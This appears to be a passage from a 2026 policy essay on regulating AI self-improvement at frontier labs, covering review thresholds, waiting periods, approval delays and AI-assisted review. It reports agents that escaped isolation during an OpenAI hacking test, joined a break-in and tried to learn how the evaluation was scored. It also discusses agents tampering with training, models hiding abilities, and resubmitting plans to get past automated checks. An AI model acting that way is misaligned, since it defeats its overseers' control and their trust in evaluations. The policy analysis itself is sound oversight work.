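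Keeping test questions private makes it harder to prepare a model for them. AI Futures Project suggests measuring models with a combined score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, that includes some private benchmarks. The evaluator would have to keep replacing the questions, because a company that runs an unreleased model on its own computers can see every question the evaluator asks.

Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest, provided they see internal models as well as released ones. But even an honest outside test that removes the company's bias can leave most of the uncertainty. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic, as well as interviews with staff, for its autumn assessment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though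 AI companies give it free use of their models. A regulator is unlikely to routinely get a much better-qualified evaluator, and METR's estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3.

### Who has to prove that a model is below the line

A threshold is appealing because harmless work would need only the tests, not a review. Most of the industry will remain in that position for some time, so a reviewer would not have to use its few experts on companies that pose little risk. The threshold matters less at the frontier. Anthropic has declared its own threshold met, so a law that copied Anthropic's definition would exempt little of the company's new frontier work.

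The danger is that the trigger comes late or that the company disputes it. Starting review too late is worse than starting it too early. If review starts three months early, the example company files for one or two models that turn out to be harmless, but with a three-month delay, one or two dangerous models may already have helped build their successors.

Legislators could therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that a frontier developer counts as past the threshold unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. It went further at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when it could no longer confidently rule out the research threshold. It promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed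 it. Under such a law, saturated tests and wide ranges would lead to review. In a dispute like the one over Anthropic's July models, the developer would have to file while experts still disagreed.

Reversing the burden of proof could hurt a company that has a harmless model but can't prove it. An earlier, simpler threshold could reduce this problem. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are easier to measure and have less demanding consequences. For example, a developer whose model reaches a 20-hour horizon might have to admit outside evaluators and report each new internal model, but need approval only at the higher threshold. The evaluators would then have spent months inside the company before anyone had to decide whether it had crossed that threshold.

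## Approval before training or before internal use

Whatever triggers a review, the rule must also specify when the developer has to stop and wait for approval. For self-improvement, the realistic options are just before a training run or just after it, before the company uses the finished model. The reviewer knows much more at the later point, but more can have gone wrong by then.

### What the reviewer knows at each point

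Suppose the example company is about to train Model 4. A reviewer deciding at this point has a description of the training run, the test results for Model 3 and the company's prediction of how much better Model 4 will be. If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer will have approved a model whose abilities differ from those the company described. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for better forecasts of a model's abilities before training, and for tests of dangerous abilities earlier in development.

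Before training, the company's precautions are much easier for a reviewer to judge than the model is, because most of the precautions already exist. An inspector can try to break into the servers that will hold the weights, check that the test environment is cut off from the internet, and see whether the monitoring software notices a planted fault. Refusing approval at this stage also wastes little money, because the chips can go to another job. After training, refusal may waste the whole run. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 70 days on 16,000 chips, which costs about $54 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and the company would likely cite that loss when arguing for approval.

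Once Model 4 exists, testers can measure what it does, but someone could also steal it. This is why METR warns that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable risk. The model may also spend weeks running code and attempting tasks during reinforcement learning, so it can misbehave before training ends.

Testing has limits at the later point too. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only when a model operates in complex, real-world conditions, and recommends that policymakers explore rules that apply before development begins. This is a fair criticism of testing, but it doesn't show that an earlier decision would be better informed. A reviewer who can't find a dangerous ability in a finished model is unlikely to find it in a plan. The argument better supports precautions that don't depend on knowing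 what the model can do, such as secure storage and tight limits on what agents can access.

### The break-in during a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. According to Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei says this incident and recursive self-improvement persuaded him that AI companies should slow down.

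Approval before internal use would not have prevented this by itself, because the agents escaped during a test, and the rule has to allow testing before approval so that the reviewer has something to judge. The rule would therefore also need conditions for testing, such as where it happens, how many agents may run at once and who can shut them down. A reviewer could set those conditions before training starts. An inspection then might also have found the weakness in the test environment, although OpenAI's own engineers had missed it.

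### Where existing laws apply

Laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require approval before training or before internal use. They impose other duties, mostly close to release.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's one early duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks apply to models that a company places on the European market. Most of them may not apply to a model that never leaves the company's research department, which is a large gap in the Act's coverage of self-improvement.

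California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Large developers must explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and must regularly send the state summaries of those assessments. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in their 2026 paper, *Trust but Verify*. They report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

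### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's trial

A waiting period also comes between training and internal use, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the model. Amodei proposes that a significantly more capable model should not help improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants a principled line between the mundane help that models have long given AI companies and a future model that builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks a waiting period could provide that line.

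The wait limits the speed of the loop but not how much of the research is automated. Agents could still do all of the research, as long as they were not the newest agents. The wait matters more as the loop gets faster. If automation cut the time needed to build a generation from 61 days to 10, a company without a waiting period could go through about 36 generations a year. Under a 60-day wait, each model in a chain would have to wait 60 days before it helped build the next, so the chain could produce only about five generations a year. The company could run several chains side by side, but every model doing the research would still be at least 60 days old.

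Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the period may get longer.

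The rule's wording depends on the purpose of the research, which would make it hard to enforce as law. An agent that finds bugs in the company's training code is doing security work, but the next model may also train faster on the repaired code. An agent that writes harder safety tests is also producing tasks that somebody could later use to train a model. Anthropic can ask its staff to respect the spirit of the rule, but an inspector would have to work out the purpose of thousands of jobs from the logs.

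Two weeks is also short for testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. That is about 28 calendar days, or twice Anthropic's wait. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively tested it for three of them. Those four weeks were apparently the longest documented access to a recent model at the time.

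### Wang's fingerprint and clock

Anna Wang (2026) proposes a more exact design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. While training a model, the developer repeatedly saves checkpoints and sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a set number of days after sending the hash, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

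The hash lets companies comply with this rule while revealing unusually little secret information. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, but even a tiny change to the weights would produce a different hash. To check whether the company waited, an inspector can compute the hash of a model in use and look up when the company filed it. The inspector needs access to the running models, but not to the research plans that companies are most reluctant to share.

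Wang would start with a wait of 10 calendar days and perhaps raise it to 90, because she thinks more capable models have problems that take longer to surface. Some appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time or when a model keeps memories between tasks. The wait would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty.

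Because the fingerprint is exact, repairing a faulty checkpoint with even a little more training gives it a new hash and restarts the waiting period. Wang therefore lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for instance when a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly patched one could stop it. The early release covers only that incident, and a higher body later confirms or revokes it.

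Training continues during the wait, and Wang gives two reasons for allowing this. If every filed checkpoint stopped the training run, developers would file fewer checkpoints and testers would see less. Stopping would also create an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods keep improving while the run is paused, so training resumes with a larger jump.

The first reason is persuasive. If a company files a checkpoint every week and each is approved automatically after 60 days, its newest approved model is always between 60 and 67 days old. If it files only finished models, it may have to work with a much older one. Self-interest would therefore lead it to send the testers checkpoints regularly.

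But the exemption for training leaves a gap. A model in reinforcement learning can write its own tasks, attempt them and grade the answers, and all of this might count as continued training of its own weights. A company could keep one run going for months, with the model doing much of the work of improving itself, while the rule restricted only what the model did outside that run. A drafter could close part of the gap by defining internal use to include any use of a checkpoint to write tasks, grade answers or write code for training, even its own.

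### How a wait differs from an approval

A waiting period ends on a known date, regardless of how anyone judges the model. It requires few staff and no standard of acceptable risk, and a company can't shorten it by lobbying the reviewer. But a fixed period delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and if testers find something alarming on day 50 of a 60-day wait, the company may still start using the model ten days later.

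Legislators can combine the two. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask for more information and extend the wait. The table below shows when the example company may start using a model for research under four different rules, assuming it finishes the model on day 0 and any wait lasts 60 days.

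| Rule | Reviewer agrees on day 20 | Reviewer agrees on day 80 | Reviewer refuses on day 20 | Reviewer never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Day 20 | Day 80 | Never | Never |
| Wait only | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Wait, with a power to block | Day 60 | Day 60 | Never | Day 60 |
| Wait and approval | Day 60 | Day 80 | Never | Never |

Amodei's plan is closest to the third row, since he would give the government a power to block as well as imposing the wait. In that version, the company can proceed with the model if the government doesn't respond, but only after 60 days in which embedded evaluators could raise an alarm. The last row is the strictest, but if the reviewer decides within 60 days, it delays the company no longer than the wait alone. This is a good reason to run the review and the wait at the same time. Starting a 30-day review only after the 60-day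 wait would add a month and give the testers nothing they couldn't have had earlier.

### How much time a wait would gain

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He hoped that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two" before critical abilities arrived. Gould and Bostock (2026) quoted this passage in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and tested his waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

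Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar results for somewhat earlier milestones:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. The calculation for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model and starts in January 2027, which would be unusually fast for a legislature. A later start would probably reduce the delay. Lifland assumes that the company keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

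The two sets of estimates agree well, but they come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Ron Bodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in *AI Takeoff*. If AI's ability to judge whether a measured gain reflects real progress improves as quickly as in the original, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If that ability improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one debatable assumption shifts the date by 20 months, about five times the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock find for a 60-day wait. The delay may be less sensitive to the assumption, because changing it would shift the dates both with and without the wait. Still, the 126-day estimate is best read as "a few months".

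On either estimate, the wait is well short of Amodei's year. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, which is far from certain, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The AI Futures Project has suggested an even longer wait, allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research.

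### Why older models keep the research moving

The delay is modest because the company does not stop working while its newest model waits. As Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The size of the handicap depends on how quickly new models arrive. The example company finishes one every 61 days, and if that pace holds, this is how it would divide its time:

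| Wait | Time spent with the newest model | One generation behind | Two generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 60 days | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 90 days | 0% | 52% | 48% |

Under Anthropic's trial, the company could use its best model for more than three-quarters of the year. Under a 60-day wait, it would nearly always be one generation behind, but a company one generation behind in November was still using the model that had been its best in September.

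METR's time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how much each new generation adds. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model can do tasks about 1.1 times as long as one finished 14 days earlier and about 1.5 times as long as one finished 60 days earlier. Using the 60-day-older model would therefore shorten the horizon by about a third. That would be inconvenient, but the agents could still do most of the same jobs, perhaps with more failures. Many jobs don't depend on the newest model at all. For example, an experiment that needs three weeks on the chips takes that long whichever model designed it.

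The handicap grows if progress speeds up. With horizons doubling every month, a model 60 days newer could do tasks nearly four times as long. This helps explain why, in Lifland's figures, the same wait delays the later milestone by more than the earlier one. A fixed wait slows development only a little at first and more once AI is greatly accelerating its own development, which is roughly how a safety rule should work. But the rule would do little in its first year, when legislators would be deciding whether it was worth keeping.

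### The delayed pretraining run

Anthropic voluntarily stopped before training when it postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. It will wait longer if it is still not satisfied with its safety and security. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Lotz quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that dangerous abilities would be delayed by only two or three days, about a twentieth of that. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, and he expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the acceleration, because it would apply repeatedly.

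Both descriptions can be accurate because they concern different things. A company that starts a run six weeks late may sell its next model six weeks late, which is a disadvantage against close rivals. But a run that begins in January can use whatever the company's researchers learned in November and December, which is the overhang that worries Wang.

The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the six weeks. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number alone doesn't show how serious they were. It would be better to fix such issues before a stronger model's weights exist than after, when a thief might be looking for ways to steal them. A reviewer who stopped a run to get serious issues fixed would do some good even if the pause didn't delay dangerous abilities.

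### Häggström's objection

Häggström, a mathematician who has long warned about catastrophic risk from AI, considers 14 days absurdly little and would rather Anthropic stopped. He supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, and that each waits 14 days during which no progress happens. The waits would then total 84 days, and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

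He meant his arithmetic to favour Anthropic, and it does. Gould and Bostock's modelled figure of 37 days is less than half his 84, mainly because real research would continue during every wait. With a 60-day wait, his arithmetic gives 360 days, nearly three times their 126. Their figures therefore support his complaint that the company's trial gains little time, even for readers who don't share his expectation of disaster.

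Wang's version of the waiting period would also give testers time with each model before it joined the research. That benefit doesn't depend on how long the wait postpones superintelligence, which weakens the case for giving up on waiting periods. Häggström also complains that Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one alone. Amodei says stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

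### Starting the clock at public release

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, favors the waiting period but would start it later, at public release. A company could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it needed to make the model safe before release, but it could not use the model in its research during that time.

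Patel's argument for the proposal is that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards to stop a customer from getting help with a biological weapon, it should trust them even less to catch agents that secretly tamper with the training of the next model. He also expects leading companies to stop releasing their best models as self-improvement becomes more valuable than sales. This trend may already be visible in Anthropic's own share of Claude usage. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (Adam Yedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which puts that share at roughly a third, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

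For the example company, this rule would be much stricter than Amodei's. If the company needed 45 days after training to prepare a model for the public, it could not use that model in its research until day 135, by which time it would have finished two more generations. The rule would also be easy to enforce, since model releases are public.

However, public use would give the reviewer less evidence of safety than it seems to. Yedidia found the argument persuasive overall but doubted that a trouble-free period in public shows a model is safe for self-improvement. Customers mostly ask for help with their own work, and they don't run a thousand agents on a company's training systems. Patel himself suggests that the public version might sensibly refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it in their own programs. In that case, three months of public use would not test the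 ability that made the wait necessary. The company would also have to show that the released version was close enough to the internal one for the public results to apply to it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the opposite mistake of delaying a finished model's public release without also delaying development and internal use. Parekh reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. Anthropic's own trial, however, would keep a new model out of capabilities research for only 14 days. Under Patel's rule, any unreleased model would have stayed out of that research throughout the pause and for 90 days afterward.

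## Approval time and the speed of automated experiments

A waiting period has a fixed length, but approval time depends on how quickly reviewers work and how many files they have to review. How much either delay slows the work depends on how long the delayed step takes.

### The delay formula

Suppose a step of research takes *T* days and its approval takes *L* days, and the company can't plan one step until it has seen the result of the step before. Each step then takes *T* + *L* days instead of *T*:

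slowdown = (*T* + *L*) / *T*

If each approval takes 30 days, a 2-day experiment takes 32 days, so a series of such experiments takes 16 times as long. A 60-day model cycle takes 90 days, which is only 1.5 times as long.

If better agents and faster code then halve the length of every step, the same 30 days cost more:

| Length of a step | Slowdown | Successive steps a year without approval | With a 30-day approval |
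|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 30 days | 2 times | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 days | 16 times | 182.5 | 11.4 |
| 1 day | 31 times | 365 | 11.8 |

If each experiment needs a 30-day approval, a company that cuts its experiments from two days to one goes from 11.4 to 11.8 successive experiments a year, because it spends nearly all its time waiting. Without the wait, the number would double. When approval takes *L* days, the company can't run more than 365 / *L* successive experiments a year, or about 12 with a 30-day approval, however fast the research gets. To allow 50, the reviewer would have to answer within about a week, even if the experiments took no time.

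The formula overstates the delay when the company can work on the next step while it waits. While its new model is under review, a company can use its old model to start designing the successor, just as it could during a waiting period.

### When a cap is useful and when it is waste

A legislature may want exactly this cap on model generations. If each model builds the next, a 30-day approval guarantees people at least a month with every model, even if agents could otherwise produce a new one every week. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that a human bottleneck in AI research is good and essential for staying in control. He wants people involved at enough points to oversee the process, but not in every task. He also thinks the fully closed loop is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. His argument supports delaying each new model much more than it supports delaying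 each experiment.

For ordinary experiments, the cap mostly wastes time. Suppose the example company needs 20 two-day experiments in a row to improve a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. This takes 40 days without approvals and 640 days with them, and the company uses a worse filter in the meantime.

Much of the approval time may also be idle. If an official spends 10 hours on a file that sits in the office for 30 days, the rest of that time protects nobody unless someone uses it to test the model or strengthen the safeguards. A delay caused only by understaffing would also disappear when the agency hired more people. A legislature that wants companies to slow down can instead impose a waiting period openly, and then the approval need take only as long as the review does.

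### What happens when filings outrun reviewers

So far *L* has been fixed at 30 days. If the reviewers can clear only 150 of the example company's 200 large training runs a year, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After one year, a new filing has 50 others ahead of it, which is four months' work. After three years, a new filing has 150 ahead of it and waits a year before anyone opens it.

Reviewers need spare capacity even when they can keep up on average, because filings arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, both vary at random and one team takes the files in order. The average time from filing to decision, in years, is then

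1 / (reviews the team can do in a year − filings in a year)

A team that could review 250 filings a year and received 200 would take an average of 1/50 of a year, or about 7 days, to approve each one. If faster research raised the number of filings to 240, the average would be 1/10 of a year, or about 37 days. A 20% increase in filings would make approval take five times as long, even though the team could still review more filings than it received. In practice the average wouldn't follow the formula exactly, because the company might drop its least valuable runs or the reviewers might start to hurry. Hurrying would keep approval time down but make the reviews less thorough.

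### What parallel work changes

The example company runs its experiments in parallel. If it runs 50,000 small experiments a year and each takes two days, about 274 are running at any moment. If each also needed a 30-day approval, about 4,100 more would be waiting for approval. If the reviewers could handle that volume, the company would still finish 50,000 experiments a year and keep its chips busy, but it could learn from a result and try again only about 11 times a year instead of 182.

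A team comparing 200 mixtures of training data in parallel would therefore lose little more than a month, while a team that needs each result to choose its next experiment would face the full slowdown. So would a series of models in which each builds the next, because Model 5 can't start work until Model 4 has built it.

Agents also make it easy to file for experiments that may never be run. Suppose a company plans five successive experiments, each with two possible results that call for different next steps. Filing for them one at a time, it would need 160 days. It could instead file on the first day for all 31 experiments it might need (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), wait 30 days, and then run five of them in 10, finishing in 40 days. The reviewers would have read 26 files for experiments that never ran, and everyone else's filings would have been delayed.

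### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how quickly research is speeding up comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

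METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

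METR made an informed guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate against the evidence Anthropic redacted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The overall result surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

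If doubling the rate of progress shortens a 60-day model cycle to 30 days, a 30-day approval would slow the company by a factor of 2 instead of 1.5. Across METR's range of speedups, 1.3 to 3, the slowdown would be between about 1.7 and 2.5. But the company might keep its 60-day cycle and make each model twice as large an improvement. The approval would then still slow it by a factor of 1.5, and each decision would cover a bigger jump in ability.

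### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, contains much larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though this overstates the gain in productivity. Quartz reports that the median respondent in a March survey of 130 employees estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks by May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much models can speed up training code, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

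The 52-fold result is directly relevant to *T* because faster code shortens experiments. But it comes from a test, and a company's real training code has presumably had most of the easy improvements already. The survey also warrants some caution, since open-source developers in an early-2025 METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much eight times as much code might increase research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate after allowing for problems such as AI writing longer code for the same job, or code that isn't much needed.

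Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor becomes 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Eight times as much code would therefore less than double the speed of progress. To double it through labor alone, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold gain across all of employees' work as very unlikely.

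### Why scarce computing power limits experiments

Agents can propose and code a thousand experiments overnight, but the company can run only as many as its chips allow. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labor with the same chips gives only about 3.5 times the progress. Companies also use their chips for more than the final training run. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI describe that run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration, in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

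Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gave AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times as much computing power to test their ideas. Progress then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which equals *K*, with labor contributing 55% of the rise and compute 45%. Dividing the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question, because experiments use computing power too.

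The argument assumes that extra computing power costs the same per unit however much the company wants. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. The company has to buy scarce chips or divert them from serving customers, so it might increase its computing power by much less than a factor of *K*. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to experiments. METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety might have helped show this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

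Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, since the extra chips may have been worth using only because AI had produced more ideas to test. More important for an approval rule, waiting for approval slows experiments less when chips are scarce. Suppose a 2-day experiment has to wait 20 days for chips. If the company can file for approval when the experiment joins that queue, a 30-day approval extends the total from 22 days to 32. That makes the process about 1.5 times as long, compared with 16 times if chips were available immediately. This works only if the design is final when the company files, so it probably suits large runs, which companies plan well ahead, better than small experiments planned at short notice.

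### A duty to understand the work

Researchers' attention is also scarce. In Ron Bodkin's model of AI takeoff, they divide their time among implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. The company runs its best small-scale result at full scale, where only part of the gain may carry over. Somebody then has to judge whether the gain that remains is real progress, and Bodkin expects AI to learn this ability slowly. In his scenario where society tries to slow takeoff, people must also understand the work and stay accountable for it, which takes more of their time.

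A rough calculation shows how this duty could limit research. If the example company has 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and understanding one experiment takes an hour, its 50,000 experiments would take a quarter of their time. Understanding 100,000 experiments would take half their time, and 200,000 would take all of it. The company would then have to hire people, run fewer experiments, or ask its researchers to understand only the results it wants to build into a model.

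Running experiments in parallel doesn't get around this limit, because each one takes somebody's time to understand. Slow approval limits only the number of experiments that can be run one after another. This limit also has people spend the time learning what the agents did instead of waiting for approval. Its weakness is that the company decides what counts as understanding, and as the workload grew it would be tempted to accept a quick look at a summary written by an agent. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which people must explain the work without help from AI, would be a check on that.

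The effect could be larger than the model's estimate, which is based on computing power growing by about 180% a year regardless of how the research is going. By Tadepalli's reasoning, a company whose researchers could use fewer results would also have less reason to buy chips for experiments.

### Batches and standing reviewers

If delay is not the purpose, the simplest way to reduce it is to approve several steps at once. With one 30-day approval for 15 planned experiments of two days each, 30 days of work takes 60 days, so the slowdown falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2. But the company must describe the fifteenth experiment before it has seen the result of the first. Either the company sticks to a plan that early results may have made pointless, or the reviewer accepts a vague description of the later steps. As the batches get longer, the rule becomes more like a program authorization.

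Reviewers who work inside the company can answer much faster. If they decide within a day, a chain of 2-day experiments takes only 1.5 times as long. They can also question the engineers directly and don't need the company's systems explained to them each time. Three reviewers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have 30 hours for each of the example company's 200 large runs, but only about 7 minutes for each small experiment. Internal review therefore seems practical for large training runs but not for anything smaller.

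The public loses some of the reviewer's independence from the company. METR disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Official reviewers who spent years inside a company would face similar pressures. A law could rotate them, restrict their later employment with the company and guarantee their access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, which would at least avoid dependence on one, but those evaluators would not approve runs.

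### AI-assisted review

An AI reviewer could read a filing in minutes, compare the code with the summary and look for similarities to runs that went wrong. Suppose it reads all 200 of the example company's filings and sends people the 20 most worrying, plus 10 chosen at random. At 10 hours a filing, human review falls from 2,000 hours a year to 300. Review could also grow with the research, since more copies of the AI reviewer could run when the company's agents submitted more filings.

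The people no longer read most of the files themselves, and they depend on a system that may share the agents' blind spots. If the same model writes and checks a filing, it could miss its own reasoning mistakes. An independent check may be hard to arrange. METR used free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze data for its assessment, so even an outside evaluator relied partly on the company's own AI. A government could run a different model, but the best one available to it might be weaker than the company's unreleased models.

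A fast automatic check also lets an applicant try again and again. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment on routine approval. If a check on filings missed 11% of dangerous ones and an agent submitted ten versions of the same bad plan, the chance of at least one passing would be about 69% if the misses were independent. Versions of one plan would probably be refused for similar reasons, so the true figure could be much lower. Repeated refusals are still a warning sign, and the check should send the next version to a person. Software also can't satisfy a legal requirement for human approval by approving a file that nobody has read, so the safest design lets the AI refuse or refer a filing but leaves every approval to a person. That person would still have to look at the routine files, which reduces the time saved.

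### Approval by silence

American drug regulation limits approval time by treating a lack of objection as approval. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may start 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency objects. The FDA can also halt a trial after it has begun. A similar rule for AI developers would make the delay predictable and prevent an overworked office from holding up a run indefinitely.

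Silent consent would not give the office any more reviewers. If they can read 150 of the example company's 200 filings a year, the other 50 runs start without review. If faster research doubles the filings, 250 of 400 runs start without review. If silence counted as refusal, those runs would join the backlog instead. Under silent consent, the company might also learn which months are busiest and file its most questionable plans then. Reviewers could respond by reading the riskiest filings first and choosing some of the rest at random, so that every plan had some chance of being read.

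Even when the government raises no objection to a drug trial, an ethics board must actively approve it before it starts. The board doesn't have to be part of the government. An AI rule could likewise require an evaluator inside the company to sign off before the government's 30 days could run out. At least one person would then have reviewed the run, although the evaluator would need protection from pressure by a company eager to start.

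## Program authorization within fixed limits

A legislature could keep the yearly program authorization and attach a few limits to it. The company would need new approval only before crossing a limit, and research inside the limits would continue during the review. Reviewers would spend their time where the program had moved furthest from the plan they approved. The limits would also reduce scope drift, because they set in advance which changes are large enough to need approval.

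### What each limit catches

The example company's authorization might contain five limits:

| Limit | What the company may do without asking | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Spend up to 15% of its computing power on making models more capable | Rapid growth in experiments, agents and training | Better methods that need fewer chips |
| Ability of the research models | Use models up to 20 points above the last approved one | Small upgrades that add up | Abilities that the tests miss or the model hides |
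| Size of one jump | Use a new model that gains up to 12 points over the one before | A training run that went much better than planned | A large gain split into small upgrades |
| Method | Train with the kinds of methods in the application | A planned change, such as letting agents grade their own training | A new method that fits an old description |
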